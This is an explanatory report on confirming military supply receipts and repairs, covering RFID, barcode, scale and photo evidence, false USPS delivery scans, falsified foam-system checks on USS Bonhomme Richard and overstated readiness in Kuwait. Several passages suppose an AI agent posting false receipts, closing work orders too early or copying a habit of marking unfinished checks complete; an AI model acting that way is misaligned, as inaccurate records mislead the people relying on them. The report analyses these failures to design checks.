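Leaving the quantity blank in the agent's draft is slightly inconvenient for the storekeeper, but it makes a false receipt less likely. If the draft already shows 200, a busy storekeeper can press "confirm" without cutting the wrapping. A blank field requires them to enter the number themselves, although they could still copy it from the packing list without counting.

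For a rough estimate of the extra work, suppose a storeroom takes in 400 deliveries a month. Checking and completing a draft takes perhaps a minute more than the count, which the staff should be doing anyway, so drafts would take about seven hours a month. If 10 percent of the orders go unanswered and each takes 15 minutes to look into, that adds another 10 hours, or 18 hours at the 2018 rate. An agent could do much of this follow-up, which is mostly writing messages and reading replies, and might well save the storeroom more time than the drafts take. These workloads are invented, and a real unit should time its own before deciding.

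During a sudden deployment the same storeroom might get 400 deliveries in two days. Letting the drafts pile up would be better then, though staff would be tempted to have the agent post receipts until things calmed down. A late receipt does less harm than a false one, and the drafts show which pallets still need a count.

### Ordering, receiving and reconciling

Organisations that handle money have long avoided letting one employee order goods, sign for them and check the accounts, usually to prevent theft. When one AI agent does all three jobs, the more common danger is that it enters the same misunderstanding in all three records. The records then agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

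Suppose an agent mistakes a carrier's email about another unit's pallet for proof that the 200 filters have arrived, and posts the receipt. At the end of the month, the same agent compares orders with receipts, finds this order complete and reports no discrepancies. If anyone asks it to double-check, it finds the email again and reaches the same conclusion. A different checker who started from the storeroom count or the supplier's list of shipments might have noticed the error.

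Giving the three jobs to three agents isn't enough, because agents that use the same language model and read the same email may well make the same mistake. Separate accounts would only make their agreement look more convincing. The checking agent needs a source that the receiving agent did not write, and it should not have permission to alter either record. If the stock account lists 200 filters and the count sheet lists 150, the checking agent can report the mismatch, but a person has to decide which number is right.

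An agent comparing the services' balances would also report many differences that aren't errors. The services reduce their balances at different points in an order, so a shipment can be gone from one account but still appear in another for a few days. If staff had to investigate all of these differences, they would soon stop reading the reports, so the agent should wait until the normal delay has passed before reporting one.

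The acknowledgement procedure already separates the parties to some extent, because the unit that wants the goods confirms their receipt to an office that does not hold them. The Defense Logistics Agency uses a similar arrangement in reverse for unwanted equipment. When its disposal branch completes a receipt, its warehouse system notifies the unit that turned the equipment in, and that unit can then close its property record. The Army had recently adopted this arrangement as of April 2026. An agent could safely close records on such a message, because another organisation has received the equipment. A D9 involves no second party, because the supplier closes its own record after hearing nothing.

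Running a second agent to reconcile the accounts takes little computing, but a person has to resolve the discrepancies it finds, and a small unit may not have anyone to spare. A forward base with a single storekeeper cannot assign receiving and checking to different people. It could send its count sheets to a higher headquarters and have someone there compare them, perhaps for a dozen bases at once, but this would add a few days' delay and require a working data link. Where there is no link, the storekeeper will have to do both jobs, and the agent should neither record the receipt nor do the final check.

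## Choosing scans, tags, sensors or signatures as confirmation

Before an agent's draft receipt can become final, a person or device has to observe the filters. Scanning the pallet's barcode takes a second, while opening every box and counting the filters may take half an hour. The quick methods prove less, and it is tempting to treat them as proof of more than they show.

In the table, identity means what the goods are, and custody means who has accepted responsibility for them.

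| Method | Identity | Place | Time | Quantity | Condition | Custody | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode scan | Of the label | Only if the scanner logs its position | Yes | No | No | No | Whether the goods match the label |
| Passive radio tag | Of the label | Within a few feet of a reader | Yes | A minimum, if every carton has a tag | No | No | Which cartons the reader missed |
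| Active radio tag | Of the container | Near a reader | Yes | No | No | No | Whether the contents list is right |
| Satellite tracker | Of the tracker | Yes, if the signals are genuine | Yes | No | No | No | Whether the tracker is still with the goods |
| Weight sensor | No | At the scale | Yes | Roughly | No | No | What makes up the weight |
| Seal sensor | Of the seal | No | Of any opening | No | No | Only that nobody opened the container | What went in before sealing |
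| Photograph | Of what is visible | If the background is recognisable | If the camera records it | Of what is visible | Visible damage | No | Whether the picture is genuine |
| Recipient's signature | No | The delivery point | Yes | Pieces at most | No | Yes | What is inside the pieces |
| Opened-box count | Yes, if the counter checks part numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Visible damage | Yes, if the receiving unit counts | Hidden faults |

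A barcode scanner reads a printed number by light, so someone has to point it at the label. Radio tags don't need a line of sight. A passive tag has no battery and uses energy from the reader's signal to send back a number. In 2005 GAO put the usual range at 3 to 10 feet and the price at 20 cents to several dollars. Active tags, which cost about $100 at the time, have a battery and a transmitter and go on containers and large equipment. Savi, a maker of military tags, gives a range of up to 400 feet in the open for one model.

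An active tag gives a position only where there is a reader. Route Fifty's *Tag Team*, on the Army's tracking network in 2003, describes fixed readers at ports, depots and other "choke points", and handheld readers for finding a specific container in a yard. A satellite tracker can also report from the road between readers, because it calculates its position from navigation satellite signals and sends it over a cellular or satellite link.

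A scale weighs everything on it, including the pallet and packaging. A seal sensor records when someone opens a container. A plain numbered seal does much the same job without electronics, as long as someone checks its number against the shipping papers.

### Missed reads and wrong contents lists

In early trials of passive tags, readers often missed goods that were in front of them. GAO reported that some trials by the Defense Department and industry had read about 90 percent of tags on individual cases and pallets, which Army officials called "not yet good enough". On fully loaded pallets, the Navy read 85 percent of the tagged items, Wal-Mart 66 percent, and the Air Force between 32 and 65 percent. Metal, liquids and dense materials interfered with the signal, so a pallet of steel oil filters would be among the hardest loads to read. Tags in the middle of a pallet were also harder to read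 than those at the edges.

When an RFID reader gets no signal, the carton may be missing or its tag may be dead. Some tags never worked. According to a survey of tag vendors that GAO cites, manufacturers damaged up to 30 percent of passive chips while attaching them to their antennas, and printing damaged another 10 to 15 percent.

Those rates are more than 20 years old and are a poor guide to equipment on sale today, but even a much better reader would often miss a tag. Suppose the 200 filters come in 20 cartons of ten, each carton has its own tag, and the reader misses tags at random. At a read rate of 85 percent, it would pick up all 20 tags on a complete pallet only about 4 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it would still miss at least one tag on almost one complete pallet in five. An agent that reported every missed tag as a missing carton would regularly send the supplier false shortage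 reports.

A successful read is much stronger evidence. If the reader picks up 16 different tags, at least 16 cartons are there. An agent should treat the number of tags read as a minimum and ask for a count when it is lower than the number of cartons ordered.

A reader can detect an active tag correctly even when the contents list linked to it is wrong. The Department of Defense's *Defense Transportation Regulation* (2011) describes "data-rich" tags, which hold the shipment data themselves, and "license plate" tags, which hold only a number that leads to the data on a server. In both formats, the contents list usually comes from the shipping documents. If the warehouse packed 150 filters and the documents show 200, every reader on the route will pick up the right tag and every screen will show 200. This counts as a successful read, because read rates measure only whether the reader detected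 the tag. Someone has to open containers and compare their contents with the lists to find out how often the lists are wrong.

### Radio tags since 2003

The Defense Department had used active tags for a decade before it made them a general requirement. In Nextgov (2003), Alan Estevez, the official in charge of the new policy, admitted that the department had been using them "ad hoc every time we go to war". The October 2003 policy, Department of Defense (2003), favoured radio tags because they need neither a line of sight nor a person to capture the data.

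The final policy, issued in July 2004, required every container leaving the continental United States to carry an active tag with its contents written into it at the point of origin, according to RFID Journal's *DOD Releases Final RFID Policy*. From January 2005, suppliers had to put passive tags on some goods bound for two large depots. By January 2007, the requirement was to cover everything except bulk goods such as sand and liquids.

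The Army's network read 3,148 active tags in March 2001 and more than 2 million in March 2003, when the invasion of Iraq began. USTRANSCOM's *AIT & ITV*, a web page written after August 2017, reports that 1,749 sites in 41 countries can read or write active tags and calls the network the largest of its kind in the world.

Passive tags were much less successful. The department expected to spend about $472 million on them from 2006 to 2011, not including the cost of making its computer systems work together, which officials thought would be the largest expense. In its own study, the department estimated savings of between $70 million and $1.78 billion, a range too wide to be much help in deciding whether to buy the tags. The Air Force and the Navy wanted better evidence before they paid for them.

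In a 2008 audit, 84 of 197 suppliers whose contracts required passive RFID tags had left them off, according to RFID Journal's *DOD Needs to Enforce Its Own RFID Mandate, Says Inspector General*. Defense One's *DOD RFID efforts converge* (2008) quotes the inspector general's report, which warned that without full use of the tags, the Defense Logistics Agency would have spent $12.2 million on an automated process that still needed "manual input, surveillance and corrective measures".

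In January 2009 GAO found that the department was not collecting the cost and performance data needed to show whether passive tags were worth the money. Without that data, the services had little reason to buy more tags, though its absence isn't evidence that the tags failed.

In March 2026, the Army was still only considering passive tags for its supply support activities, the storerooms that serve its units. *Army previews apps that put supply chain power into Soldier's hands* (Grant, 2026) quotes Rich Martin, a supply official, who says that tags could replace long wall-to-wall inventories there if the Army changed some of its policy and vendors changed their packaging. The article also describes ParaLine, an app that soldiers use to scan the identification marks on equipment. The app cut one medical company's inventory from weeks to a few days. A soldier who scans each item by hand also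 sees it, which isn't necessary with a reader that takes in the whole room at once.

Current rules favour automatic methods but do not require any particular one. The Department of Defense's *DoD Supply Chain Materiel Management Procedures* (2019) requires the services to use automatic identification "wherever possible". A commander who finds it impracticable for tracking property must sign a memorandum explaining why, and the decision comes up for review every two years. Under USTRANSCOM's *Defense Transportation Regulation* (2026), a missing or unreadable tag or barcode is a reportable supply discrepancy, so a unit can report a bad tag even when the goods are fine. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DEDSO Activity Report April 2026* (2026) describes a planned move from the tracking systems behind the tags towards a single modernised system for in-transit visibility. Officials were still working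 out its technical requirements that month.

### "Delivered" scans at the post office

The US Postal Service has published far more about false scans than any armed force has. Its carriers are supposed to scan a package at the delivery address, and their newer handheld devices record the GPS location of the scan. The Postal Service uses the time of that scan to measure how long delivery took, so scanning a package at the post office before it is delivered makes delivery look faster than it was.

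*Package Delivery Scanning*, a nationwide audit by the Postal Service's inspector general, covers the second half of 2016, when staff scanned over 2 billion packages. The auditors identified 25.5 million scans made between 7 p.m. and when the carrier left for deliveries the next morning. About 1.9 million of these recorded a delivery or attempted delivery while the package was still at the post office. Another 15.3 million were made elsewhere, and the auditors did not count them as improper. They could not judge the remaining 8.3 million, which had no location data.

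The proven cases come to about 0.1 percent of all packages. That is a minimum, since the auditors didn't test scans made during the day. At individual post offices the problem could be much worse:

- At one station in Raleigh, North Carolina, staff wrongly scanned 41,367 packages as delivered in five months of 2020, according to The Hill's *Audit finds NC post office marked over 40K packages delivered*. Carriers also recorded obstacles such as an animal at the address while they were between half a mile and 11 miles away.
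- USPS OIG's *Mail Delivery, Customer Service, and Property Conditions Review* (2023) found 2,726 improper scans at a post office in Stockbridge, Georgia, over three months of 2022. About 28 percent of them recorded the package as delivered.
- Auditors who sampled 409 packages at nine post offices in 2021 found that staff had scanned 172 of them improperly, or 42 percent, as the television station WMAR reported.

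The 42 percent covers improper scans of every kind among packages that auditors sampled at post offices, so it isn't a rate for all deliveries. Steiner (2023) reports a separate audit in which 64 percent of the tracking messages for the packages examined were inaccurate, which is a still broader category. These figures can't predict how often a military storekeeper would scan a pallet in the wrong place, but they show that a scan can't be trusted just because a machine made it.

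The position data made the nationwide audit possible. Of the 8.3 million scans the auditors could not judge, 6 million came from older devices that recorded no position. An earlier audit of Chicago, also titled *Package Delivery Scanning*, began when USPS OIG investigators heard that carriers might be falsifying scans. The auditors checked partly by reading customers' social media posts. A base whose scanners don't record position would likewise have to rely on complaints.

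After the nationwide audit, the inspector general recommended that the device warn anyone who tries to record a delivery at the post office, and that typed entries have their own reason code. Both ideas would suit a storeroom, where an agent could refuse to draft a receipt from a scan made 11 miles from the base and treat a typed document number as weaker evidence than a scanned one. Audits also seem to reduce improper scans. USPS OIG's *Field Operations Service Review* found that improper scans at the office had fallen at 58 of 72 sites auditors had visited before, although they were still a problem elsewhere.

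### Signatures and photographs

Under American transport rules, a carrier's proof of delivery doesn't have to show what was in the boxes, so a receiver can properly sign for an unopened pallet. A driver with other stops to make will rarely wait while someone checks the contents. A clerk or an agent makes an error by later treating that signature as a count.

A signature is still the best evidence of custody because it identifies a person an investigator can call. The recipient can make it more useful by writing "one pallet, contents not counted" beside it. An agent that reads this note should not post a receipt for 200 filters, but it may never see the note if the carrier's system passes on only the name and time.

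Photographs used to be hard to fake in the few minutes a delivery takes. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes a driver in Austin, Texas, who accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered, and then sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's front door. The customer, Byrne Hobart, posted the picture online beside a photograph of his real door. DoorDash banned the driver and gave Hobart a refund.

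Accounts differ on how good the fake was. According to Small, the real door looked nothing like the one in the picture. The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* found that the fake roughly matched the door's leaded glass, the tiled porch and the doormat, but that the flat lighting and airbrushed look showed it was fake. Hobart admitted that such a story would be easy to invent, but DoorDash evidently believed it. Better image generators will remove the odd lighting, so inspecting pictures closely will not work as a lasting defence.

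Hobart caught the fake because he was at the address and had no food. A planner 6,000 miles from a storeroom can't check a photograph that way, and neither can an AI agent. A photograph is stronger evidence if the scanning app takes it directly, refuses uploads from the phone's gallery and sends it with the location and time. Even then, it shows only the outside of the pallet or the top layer of an open box. Photographs are most useful for documenting damage, since a picture of a crushed carton helps with a claim and a storekeeper has little reason to fake one.

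### What a software log proves

Suppose an agent posts a receipt for 200 filters at 2:05 p.m. The log records the time, the agent's account, the document number, the quantity and the database's success message. A well-designed log can also carry a digital signature that exposes any later change. These records prove that the agent wrote the entry at 2:05, but not that the filters arrived. The log would be identical if the pallet were lost or still in transit.

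The Raleigh post office had accurate logs in this sense, because somebody did scan 41,367 labels. Such records can also trigger payments. The Associated Press' *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) reports the guilty plea of a former driver who conspired with others to make the company pay for deliveries that never occurred. Presumably the company paid because its software treated those deliveries as complete.

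If someone asks whether the filters arrived, the agent should answer from a record made at the dock, such as a count sheet or a scale reading, and not from its own receipt.

The agent's log is more useful for discrediting a receipt than for confirming one. If it shows that the agent recorded 200 filters as received without first reading a count or a scan, the entry had no basis, even if it later turns out to be right. The log of a scale or a gate reader is better evidence because each line comes from weighing or detecting the goods. But if the agent can write to the scale's data file, the weights there are no better evidence than the receipt, so the device should store its readings where the agent can read but not change them.

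### A scan and a scale

Two cheap methods used together can sometimes answer a question that neither can answer alone. For example, if each filter weighs 2 pounds and the pallet and packaging weigh 50 pounds, a complete pallet of 200 filters weighs 450 pounds.

A storekeeper scans the label on a newly arrived pallet and finds that it belongs to an order for 200 filters. The scan doesn't show how many filters are on the pallet, so the storekeeper puts it on a floor scale, which reads 350 pounds. The weight alone wouldn't reveal a shortage, because pallets of every weight cross the dock. But the scan has identified the order, and a pallet of 200 of these filters should weigh 450 pounds. This one is 100 pounds light, the weight of 50 filters. The check takes about a minute and doesn't require cutting the wrapping. It gives the agent good reason not to post 200 filters as received, and the storekeeper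 good reason to open the boxes.

The weight the shipper recorded can help show where the filters went. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Transportation Regulation* (2016), shippers record each shipment's weight, including the pallet, in whole pounds.

| Calculated from the order | Shipper's record | Scale at the base | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 lb | 450 lb | 450 lb | The pallet is complete |
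| 450 lb | 450 lb | 350 lb | Filters went missing on the way, or the shipper never weighed the pallet |
| 450 lb | 350 lb | 350 lb | The warehouse packed only 150 |

An agent that compared only the shipper's weight with the base's scale reading would accept the short-packed pallet, because both are 350 pounds. To catch the shortage, the agent has to calculate the expected weight from the order. If the shipper's record shows 450 pounds but the base measures 350, and the container seal is intact, theft on the way is unlikely. The shipper probably copied the weight from a catalogue instead of weighing the pallet.

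Weight alone doesn't confirm that the right filters arrived, because a pallet of the wrong ones could also weigh 450 pounds. A wooden pallet could absorb enough water to offset the weight of two or three missing filters. For rubber rings that weigh a fraction of an ounce, rounding alone would hide a large shortage. Catalogue weights may also be wrong, so a unit should weigh a few filters before it relies on the calculation.

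### Jamming, lost links and radio silence

Navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, which makes them easy to disrupt. A jammer drowns them in noise, so the tracker can't calculate its position. A spoofer transmits fake signals that make the tracker calculate the wrong position.

For record-keeping, jamming is usually the smaller problem, because it leaves a gap that people can see. The software should show the gap and the time of the last good position. If it keeps showing the old position as current, a moving truck will look as though it has stopped. An agent shouldn't assume that every gap means an attack. In the US Postal Service's nationwide audit, conducted in peacetime, about 2.3 million scans from devices with satellite positioning had no location, and the auditors attributed most of these to obstructed signals.

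Spoofing a tracker's satellite signal can make a truck appear to have arrived when it hasn't. A simple speed check will catch a position that jumps 90 miles in half an hour, but not one that a spoofer shifts gradually. A better check is a record made at a location known without satellites, such as by a tag reader bolted to the base's gate or by the gate guard. If the tracker shows the truck inside the base but neither the reader nor the guard has recorded it, the agent should leave the arrival unconfirmed and ask someone to look.

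Tags and readers also need power and a connection. "If we have stable power and communications, it works fine," Ann Scotti, who ran the Army's tagging office, told Route Fifty in 2003. Units in Iraq that year had kits with solar panels and satellite antennas to supply both. A newer contract combines active tags, satellite links and portable kits for "austere or hostile environments", according to RFID Journal's *U.S. Department of Defense Signs New Contract for Supply Chain Visibility*. Such kits help where there is no infrastructure, but they can't send data while the enemy is jamming the satellite link or the unit has orders not to transmit.

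USTRANSCOM led a change from data-rich tags to license plate tags, which carry only a number. The contents list stays in a protected database, so somebody with a stolen reader can't learn what is in a container. But a unit that has lost its connection to the database can no longer learn this from the tag either. Downloading the lists for inbound containers while the connection still works, or keeping a paper list inside each container, would get around this.

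Paper is also the official fallback at the shipping end. When the freight system is down, USTRANSCOM's *Defense Transportation Regulation* (2026) has transport staff write out a bill of lading with the pieces, weight and dimensions, get the driver's signature and enter the data once the system returns. A receiving unit can do the same with a count sheet, as long as it records when it counted. Suppose a storekeeper counts 150 filters on Monday, mechanics take 30, and the link returns on Thursday. If the agent enters 150 as Thursday's balance, the record shows 30 filters too many. To enter the right balance, the agent needs the time of the count, the time of the entry and the issues in between.

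Choosing a confirmation method is hardest for a unit that must stay hidden, because an enemy with direction-finding equipment can locate anything that transmits, including trackers that report on a schedule, active tags that respond to a reader, and the readers themselves. A passive tag's short range doesn't protect the unit, because the reader has to send a strong signal that carries much further than the tag's reply. License plate tags hide a container's contents, but an enemy can still detect the transmission.

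A unit can end electronic tracking at the last base where transmitting is acceptable. Staff there take a final reading and switch off or remove the trackers. Beyond that point the unit relies on seals, signatures, counts and barcode scanners with their wireless links turned off, none of which gives off a significant radio signal. The results go back by courier or in the next message the unit has to send anyway. A planner at headquarters may receive no updates for several days, and an agent must not fill the gap in the records with an estimate.

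Friendly governments can also rule out radio tags. Army officials told GAO in 2005 that the military does not use them in countries that refuse permission for the frequencies.

### When nobody can confirm

If no one can reach the goods, the record should show the last observation and what remains unknown. For the filters, it might read: "Gate reader at the port, June 9, container tag only. Truck left June 10. Link lost. Quantity unknown. Ask the unit by June 14." The goods stay listed as expected or assumed and don't count as stock on hand.

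The quantity should be blank, because a zero would mean that someone looked and found nothing. The date for the next question matters just as much, since without one the entry could stay unresolved as long as a false receipt. An agent can track the date, send the question, and suggest the most easily obtained evidence that would settle the matter, such as an account from a driver who passed through the base yesterday.

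Soldiers can use supplies before the receipt is posted. This answers much of a serious objection to waiting for confirmation, which is that requiring a count before every receipt could delay supplies they need now. Mechanics can take 30 filters off the pallet as soon as it arrives, provided the storekeeper notes them. That evening, the storekeeper can count the remaining 170 and add the 30 to get the total of 200. Posting the receipt a day late doesn't delay the next order either, because the software already counts the filters as due in.

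The objection is stronger when it comes to labour. If 50 pallets arrive in a day and each takes half an hour to open and count, the job takes 25 hours of labour, and the people doing it may also be needed to load trucks. Scanning and weighing all 50 would take less than an hour. The storekeeper could then open the pallets with the wrong weight first and leave the rest as assumed until there is time to count them. When an entry is late, a vendor may also wait longer for payment, and a manager can't offer the filters to another unit that is short of them.

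How long a unit should wait for confirmation depends on how soon someone would notice a mistake. Soldiers draw bottled water every day and will report a missing pallet almost at once, so the unit can move the water on a signature and a quick look, then correct the record that night. Nobody may need a spare pump for a year, so the storekeeper should open the box before anyone posts a receipt. The delay does little harm because nobody is waiting for the pump. A part for a grounded helicopter is urgent, but the mechanic will open the box within minutes of its arrival and can report what was in it.

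## Confirming that a repair was done

Confirming that a mechanic fitted the right part to a helicopter is harder than confirming that the part arrived. A delivery involves a carrier who wants a signature and a unit that wants its goods, and if they disagree, one of them will complain. With a repair, the same workshop often does the work, inspects it and closes the record. A delivery also leaves goods to count, while a skipped maintenance check may have no visible effect for months. A pump that a sailor tested this morning looks just like one that nobody has touched for a year, and both will probably start.

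### From fault report to closed work order

A work order is the record of one job on one piece of equipment. Forms and software differ, but most repairs follow roughly the same steps.

| Step | Evidence it can leave | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reports a fault | A dated note with the mileage | The cause is unknown |
| Mechanic diagnoses it | A meter reading or fault code | There may be a second fault |
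| Storeroom issues the part | An issue record, sometimes with a serial number | Nobody may have fitted it |
| Mechanic does the work | Hours booked, the removed part, a photograph | The work may be poor |
| Someone inspects it | A name and a list of what they looked at | Faults may be hidden behind covers |
| Someone tests it | A measurement or a witnessed result | The repair may not last |
| Someone closes the work order | A name and a time | Any of the above |

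Closing a work order is paperwork, like closing a supply order, but it also puts the truck back on the list of vehicles that are ready to use. Booked hours are weak evidence that a repair was done, since mechanics have to record their time against some job regardless of what they did that day.

Routine checks leave even less evidence than repairs. They involve no fault to report and often no part to replace, so a signature is the only evidence unless the check requires a measurement. The best-documented false maintenance records are for routine checks.

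### Fire stations and foam on USS Bonhomme Richard

On July 12, 2020, a fire broke out on USS Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious assault ship undergoing maintenance in San Diego. It burned for more than four days, and the Navy gave up plans to keep the ship in service. The Navy attributes the fire to arson, although ProPublica reported that the evidence was scant. The Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire* (2021) focuses on why the crew could not put the fire out. Its investigators interviewed more than 375 people and compared the maintenance records with what sailors remembered doing.

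The ship had 216 fire stations, where sailors connect hoses. Records listed 187 of them as inactive, meaning that the crew had stopped routine maintenance on them. The Los Angeles Times (2021) reported that these stations had equipment problems or that nobody had inspected them. The investigators noted that an inactive station might still work, but nobody had tested it. In this case the record was accurate, but the ship's leaders wrongly regarded the stations as fully operational, and the captain did not know how many were inactive.

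The crew could not use any of the three stations nearest the fire. One had a disconnected hose and another had no hoses at all. At the third, one hose was cut and the other was connected to something else. An inspection in March had found a hose missing at what was evidently the second of these stations, but the inspector listed it on the back of the sheet. The officer who signed for the corrections in April signed only for the items on the front.

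The records for the firefighting foam system, by contrast, were false. The crew had to get two of the six foam stations working before the ship took on fuel on April 7, 2020. The required check included trying every remote button on a console in the damage control centre. A sailor responsible for the console's electronics told investigators that it had no power at the time because a contractor had not yet connected a cable. The crew recorded the check as complete on April 6. They also recorded maintenance on 13 foam hose reels, although nobody could have completed the work on three of them, which were tagged out of service.

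One sailor said his superiors had told him to sign for the check even if the system did not work, and to report any faults by word of mouth. Another, listed as having taken part, did not remember doing so and said he had been trained to sign for checks he could not complete as written. The chief in charge described "lots of pressure" to meet the fuel deadline. The captain later gave two of the sailors medals for restoring the stations with "zero discrepancies", and believed until the fire that both stations worked fully.

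The investigators called the false certification "a fraudulent act", but some of the sailors seem to have been following a local habit in which "complete" meant that they had done what they could and told the petty officer about the rest. An AI agent that learned from the ship's past records would pick up the habit of marking unfinished checks "complete", but not of warning the petty officer, because the sailors gave those warnings aloud.

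These entries alone do not explain the loss of the ship. The investigators thought that the foam system, even partly working, could have slowed the fire, but nobody turned it on. During the fire, one sailor believed the system was completely inoperable and another believed it was fully available. An accurate record would have helped mainly by showing the duty crew which buttons worked. The false entries also hampered the investigation, because the fire had destroyed much of the equipment and investigators could not rely on the records to establish its condition.

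Such records matter most for ships under repair. GAO reports that 13 of the Navy's 15 major fires from May 2008 to July 2020 happened on ships undergoing maintenance, when crews have switched off or dismantled much of the ship's equipment.

The investigators recommended that commanders spot-check whether crews record a check as complete only after doing it exactly as written. A checklist in the Naval Safety Command's *Afloat Damage Control* (2025) has inspectors look at the equipment itself, for example to see whether each foam hose has a label showing the date of its last pressure test. Somebody could write a false date on the label, but the inspector has to find the hose to read it.

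### Ready on paper in Kuwait

The Army keeps vehicles and weapons in Kuwait for units that may need them in a hurry, and pays a contractor to maintain them. In August 2022 it ordered the local battalion to send 29 Humvees to Ukraine. The battalion had reported 28 of them as fully mission capable. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Maintenance Concerns for the Army's Prepositioned Stock–5 Equipment Designated for Ukraine* (2023), the battalion found after the order came that 26 were not fully mission capable. They had dead batteries, fluid leaks, faulty gauges and broken door latches.

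Within five days the contractor had repaired 23 of the 26, and the battalion later reported that every fault on the 29 vehicles had been corrected. When the vehicles reached Poland, 25 of them had tyres with dry rot. One vehicle's tyre shredded during delivery to the Ukrainians, and then the spare failed too.

Not all of this was false reporting. The technical manual did not explicitly cover sidewall cracks, so a mechanic could have honestly completed every item in it and still passed the tyres. Batteries also die and seals leak on vehicles that nobody drives, so a rating that was right in spring can be wrong by August.

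The contractor's work on six howitzers is harder to excuse. It had not done their quarterly and annual services for about 19 months. When a repair team arrived from the United States, the contractor presented one howitzer as fully mission capable. Team members and Army contract overseers judged that it "would have killed somebody" in that condition.

A wider audit of the same stock, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Management of Army Prepositioned Stock–5 Equipment* (2024), found that 25 of the 57 items auditors inspected had faults that made them unfit for use, and that the Army had overstated the readiness of the stock as a whole. Of the 15,573 items that needed a service plan in September 2023, more than 15,570 lacked a valid one in GCSS-Army, the Army's system for maintenance records. Without a plan, a service has no due date, so an agent searching the system for overdue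 maintenance would find almost nothing.

The trouble extended beyond vehicles and weapons to the Army's stored "tent cities", which are containers packed with housing and kitchens. Army Times' *Army mismanaged CENTCOM stockpiles of troop support modules* (2025) describes a later audit that found they were poorly maintained.

### How an agent could close a job too early

An agent with permission to close work orders could make the same kind of false entry by treating a sign that the work was likely as evidence that someone had done it.

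A record that a part was issued doesn't prove that the repair was done. If the storeroom issues a starter motor on Monday, the agent may see that nothing is outstanding and close the job, although the mechanic doesn't plan to fit the motor until Thursday. A repair can also be real without an issue record. To get the Humvees ready, the contractor in Kuwait took parts from other Humvees, including a transmission. An agent that updated only the repaired vehicle's record would leave the stripped one listed as ready.

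Messages from mechanics are just as easy to misread. "Truck 14 is sorted" might mean that the truck is fixed, that the part has arrived or that another workshop has agreed to take the job. A colleague would know which from the morning's conversation, but an agent without that context should ask the mechanic.

The most damaging shortcut is to close a scheduled service because its date has passed. This removes the reminder and usually resets the due date for the next service. If an agent had done this with the howitzers, the records would have shown 19 months without maintenance as six quarterly services and an annual one, all on time.

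An agent can also make the opposite mistake and leave a job open after the mechanic has finished. The truck then sits idle until somebody asks about it, which is a nuisance but seldom dangerous.

The clearest public example of AI in military repair records is CheckMate, an Army app that was in development in March 2026. Grant reports that it will guide soldiers through vehicle inspections, use AI to help them diagnose faults and let them order parts from the same device. It will draw on live data from GCSS-Army. These tasks come early in a work order, and Grant does not mention using the app to close one.

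An app such as CheckMate could improve the evidence for routine checks if it required a reading at each step and recorded the time. The times would make it easy to spot a soldier who marked 30 items as passed in one minute. If the app required only a tap on "OK", soldiers would sign off checks faster than on paper, but there would be no more evidence that they had done them.

A sensible policy limits an agent to opening work orders, ordering parts, following up on late jobs, and recording "part issued" or "mechanic reports finished" in those words. A person should close the job by entering a test or inspection result in a field the agent leaves blank.

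### Matching the evidence to the danger

As with receipts, how much evidence it takes to confirm a repair depends partly on how soon ordinary use would reveal a mistake. It also depends on how much harm a bad repair could do.

| Job | If the record is false | When use would reveal it | Evidence worth requiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab heater | The driver is cold | The next cold day | The mechanic's own entry |
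| Starter motor | The truck is stranded | The next start | A logged engine start |
| Oil and filter change | The engine wears out early | After months | The old filter, or a photograph of the new one with the mileage |
| Brakes | A crash | Perhaps the first hard stop | A measured test and a second inspector |
| Ship's foam system | The loss of the ship | Only in a fire | A test of every control, watched by someone from another team |

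A functional test is usually the best evidence of a repair because it checks whether the equipment does what the user needs. But testing a fire extinguisher this way would empty it, so for such equipment a unit has to rely on weight, pressure and an inspection.

Sensor readings are useful if they come straight from the equipment. In the hours before the Bonhomme Richard fire, eight log entries listed the ship's fire main pressure as exactly 200 pounds per square inch. The pumps could have held the pressure steady, or a sailor could have copied the previous entry. A gauge that saved its own readings would have shown which happened.

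The old part shows that somebody took something off a vehicle. It is better evidence if its serial number matches the one in the vehicle's file, because a worn part could otherwise have come from a scrap bin. A photograph taken before the mechanic puts the cover back can show the new part, but not whether the bolts are tight.

Second inspectors help only if they check the work themselves. Several sailors' names were on the foam check on the Bonhomme Richard, but all of them belonged to the crew that had to meet the fuel deadline, and the extra names did not make the entry more accurate. An inspector from another workshop would have had less reason to sign an inaccurate entry. Small units may not have time for outside inspections of every job, but the burden is modest if they reserve them for dangerous ones. If a workshop closes 100 jobs a month and 15 involve brakes or steering, inspecting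 those 15 for half an hour each would take seven and a half hours a month.

### A brake repair

Suppose a driver reports that a light truck pulls to the right when braking. A mechanic finds that the left front caliper, which squeezes the brake pads against the disc, is leaking fluid onto the pads and weakening that brake. The job is to replace the caliper and pads, bleed the air out of the brake line and test the brakes.

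On Tuesday the storeroom issues the parts, and the mechanic writes, "Got everything for 14, brakes sorted." The agent takes this to mean the repair is done and closes the work order, so the truck returns to the ready list with the leaking caliper still on it.

The table compares this false closure with two others that are easy to make: fitting the new parts to the wrong wheel and leaving air in the line.

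| Evidence | Would it expose that nobody did the work? | The wrong wheel? | Air in the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts issue record | No | No | No |
| Mechanic's message | No | No | No |
| Brake fluid warning light is off | No, if someone topped up the fluid | No | No |
| Request for the old caliper | Yes, unless someone produces another one | Yes, if it is marked left or right | No |
| Request for a photograph of the new caliper | Yes, if the picture must be new and genuine | Only if it shows which wheel | No |
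| Brake force at each wheel | Yes | Yes | Usually, if the record includes both forces |

A roller brake tester supplies the last row. It turns the wheels and measures how hard each brake resists. To compare the two front brakes, a mechanic can calculate:

*difference = (stronger force − weaker force) ÷ stronger force*

Suppose the right brake measures 10 kilonewtons and the left, still leaking, measures 6, a difference of 40 percent. If the mechanic fits the new parts on the right brake, the difference stays the same. A proper repair might raise the left to 9.5 kilonewtons, which would reduce the difference to 5 percent.

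Air in the brake line is harder to detect. On many trucks both front brakes share one fluid circuit, so trapped air can weaken them equally. If both brakes measure 6, the difference is zero, and an agent that received only the difference would see a perfect result for a truck that takes much too long to stop. The record therefore needs both forces and the minimum force for that model.

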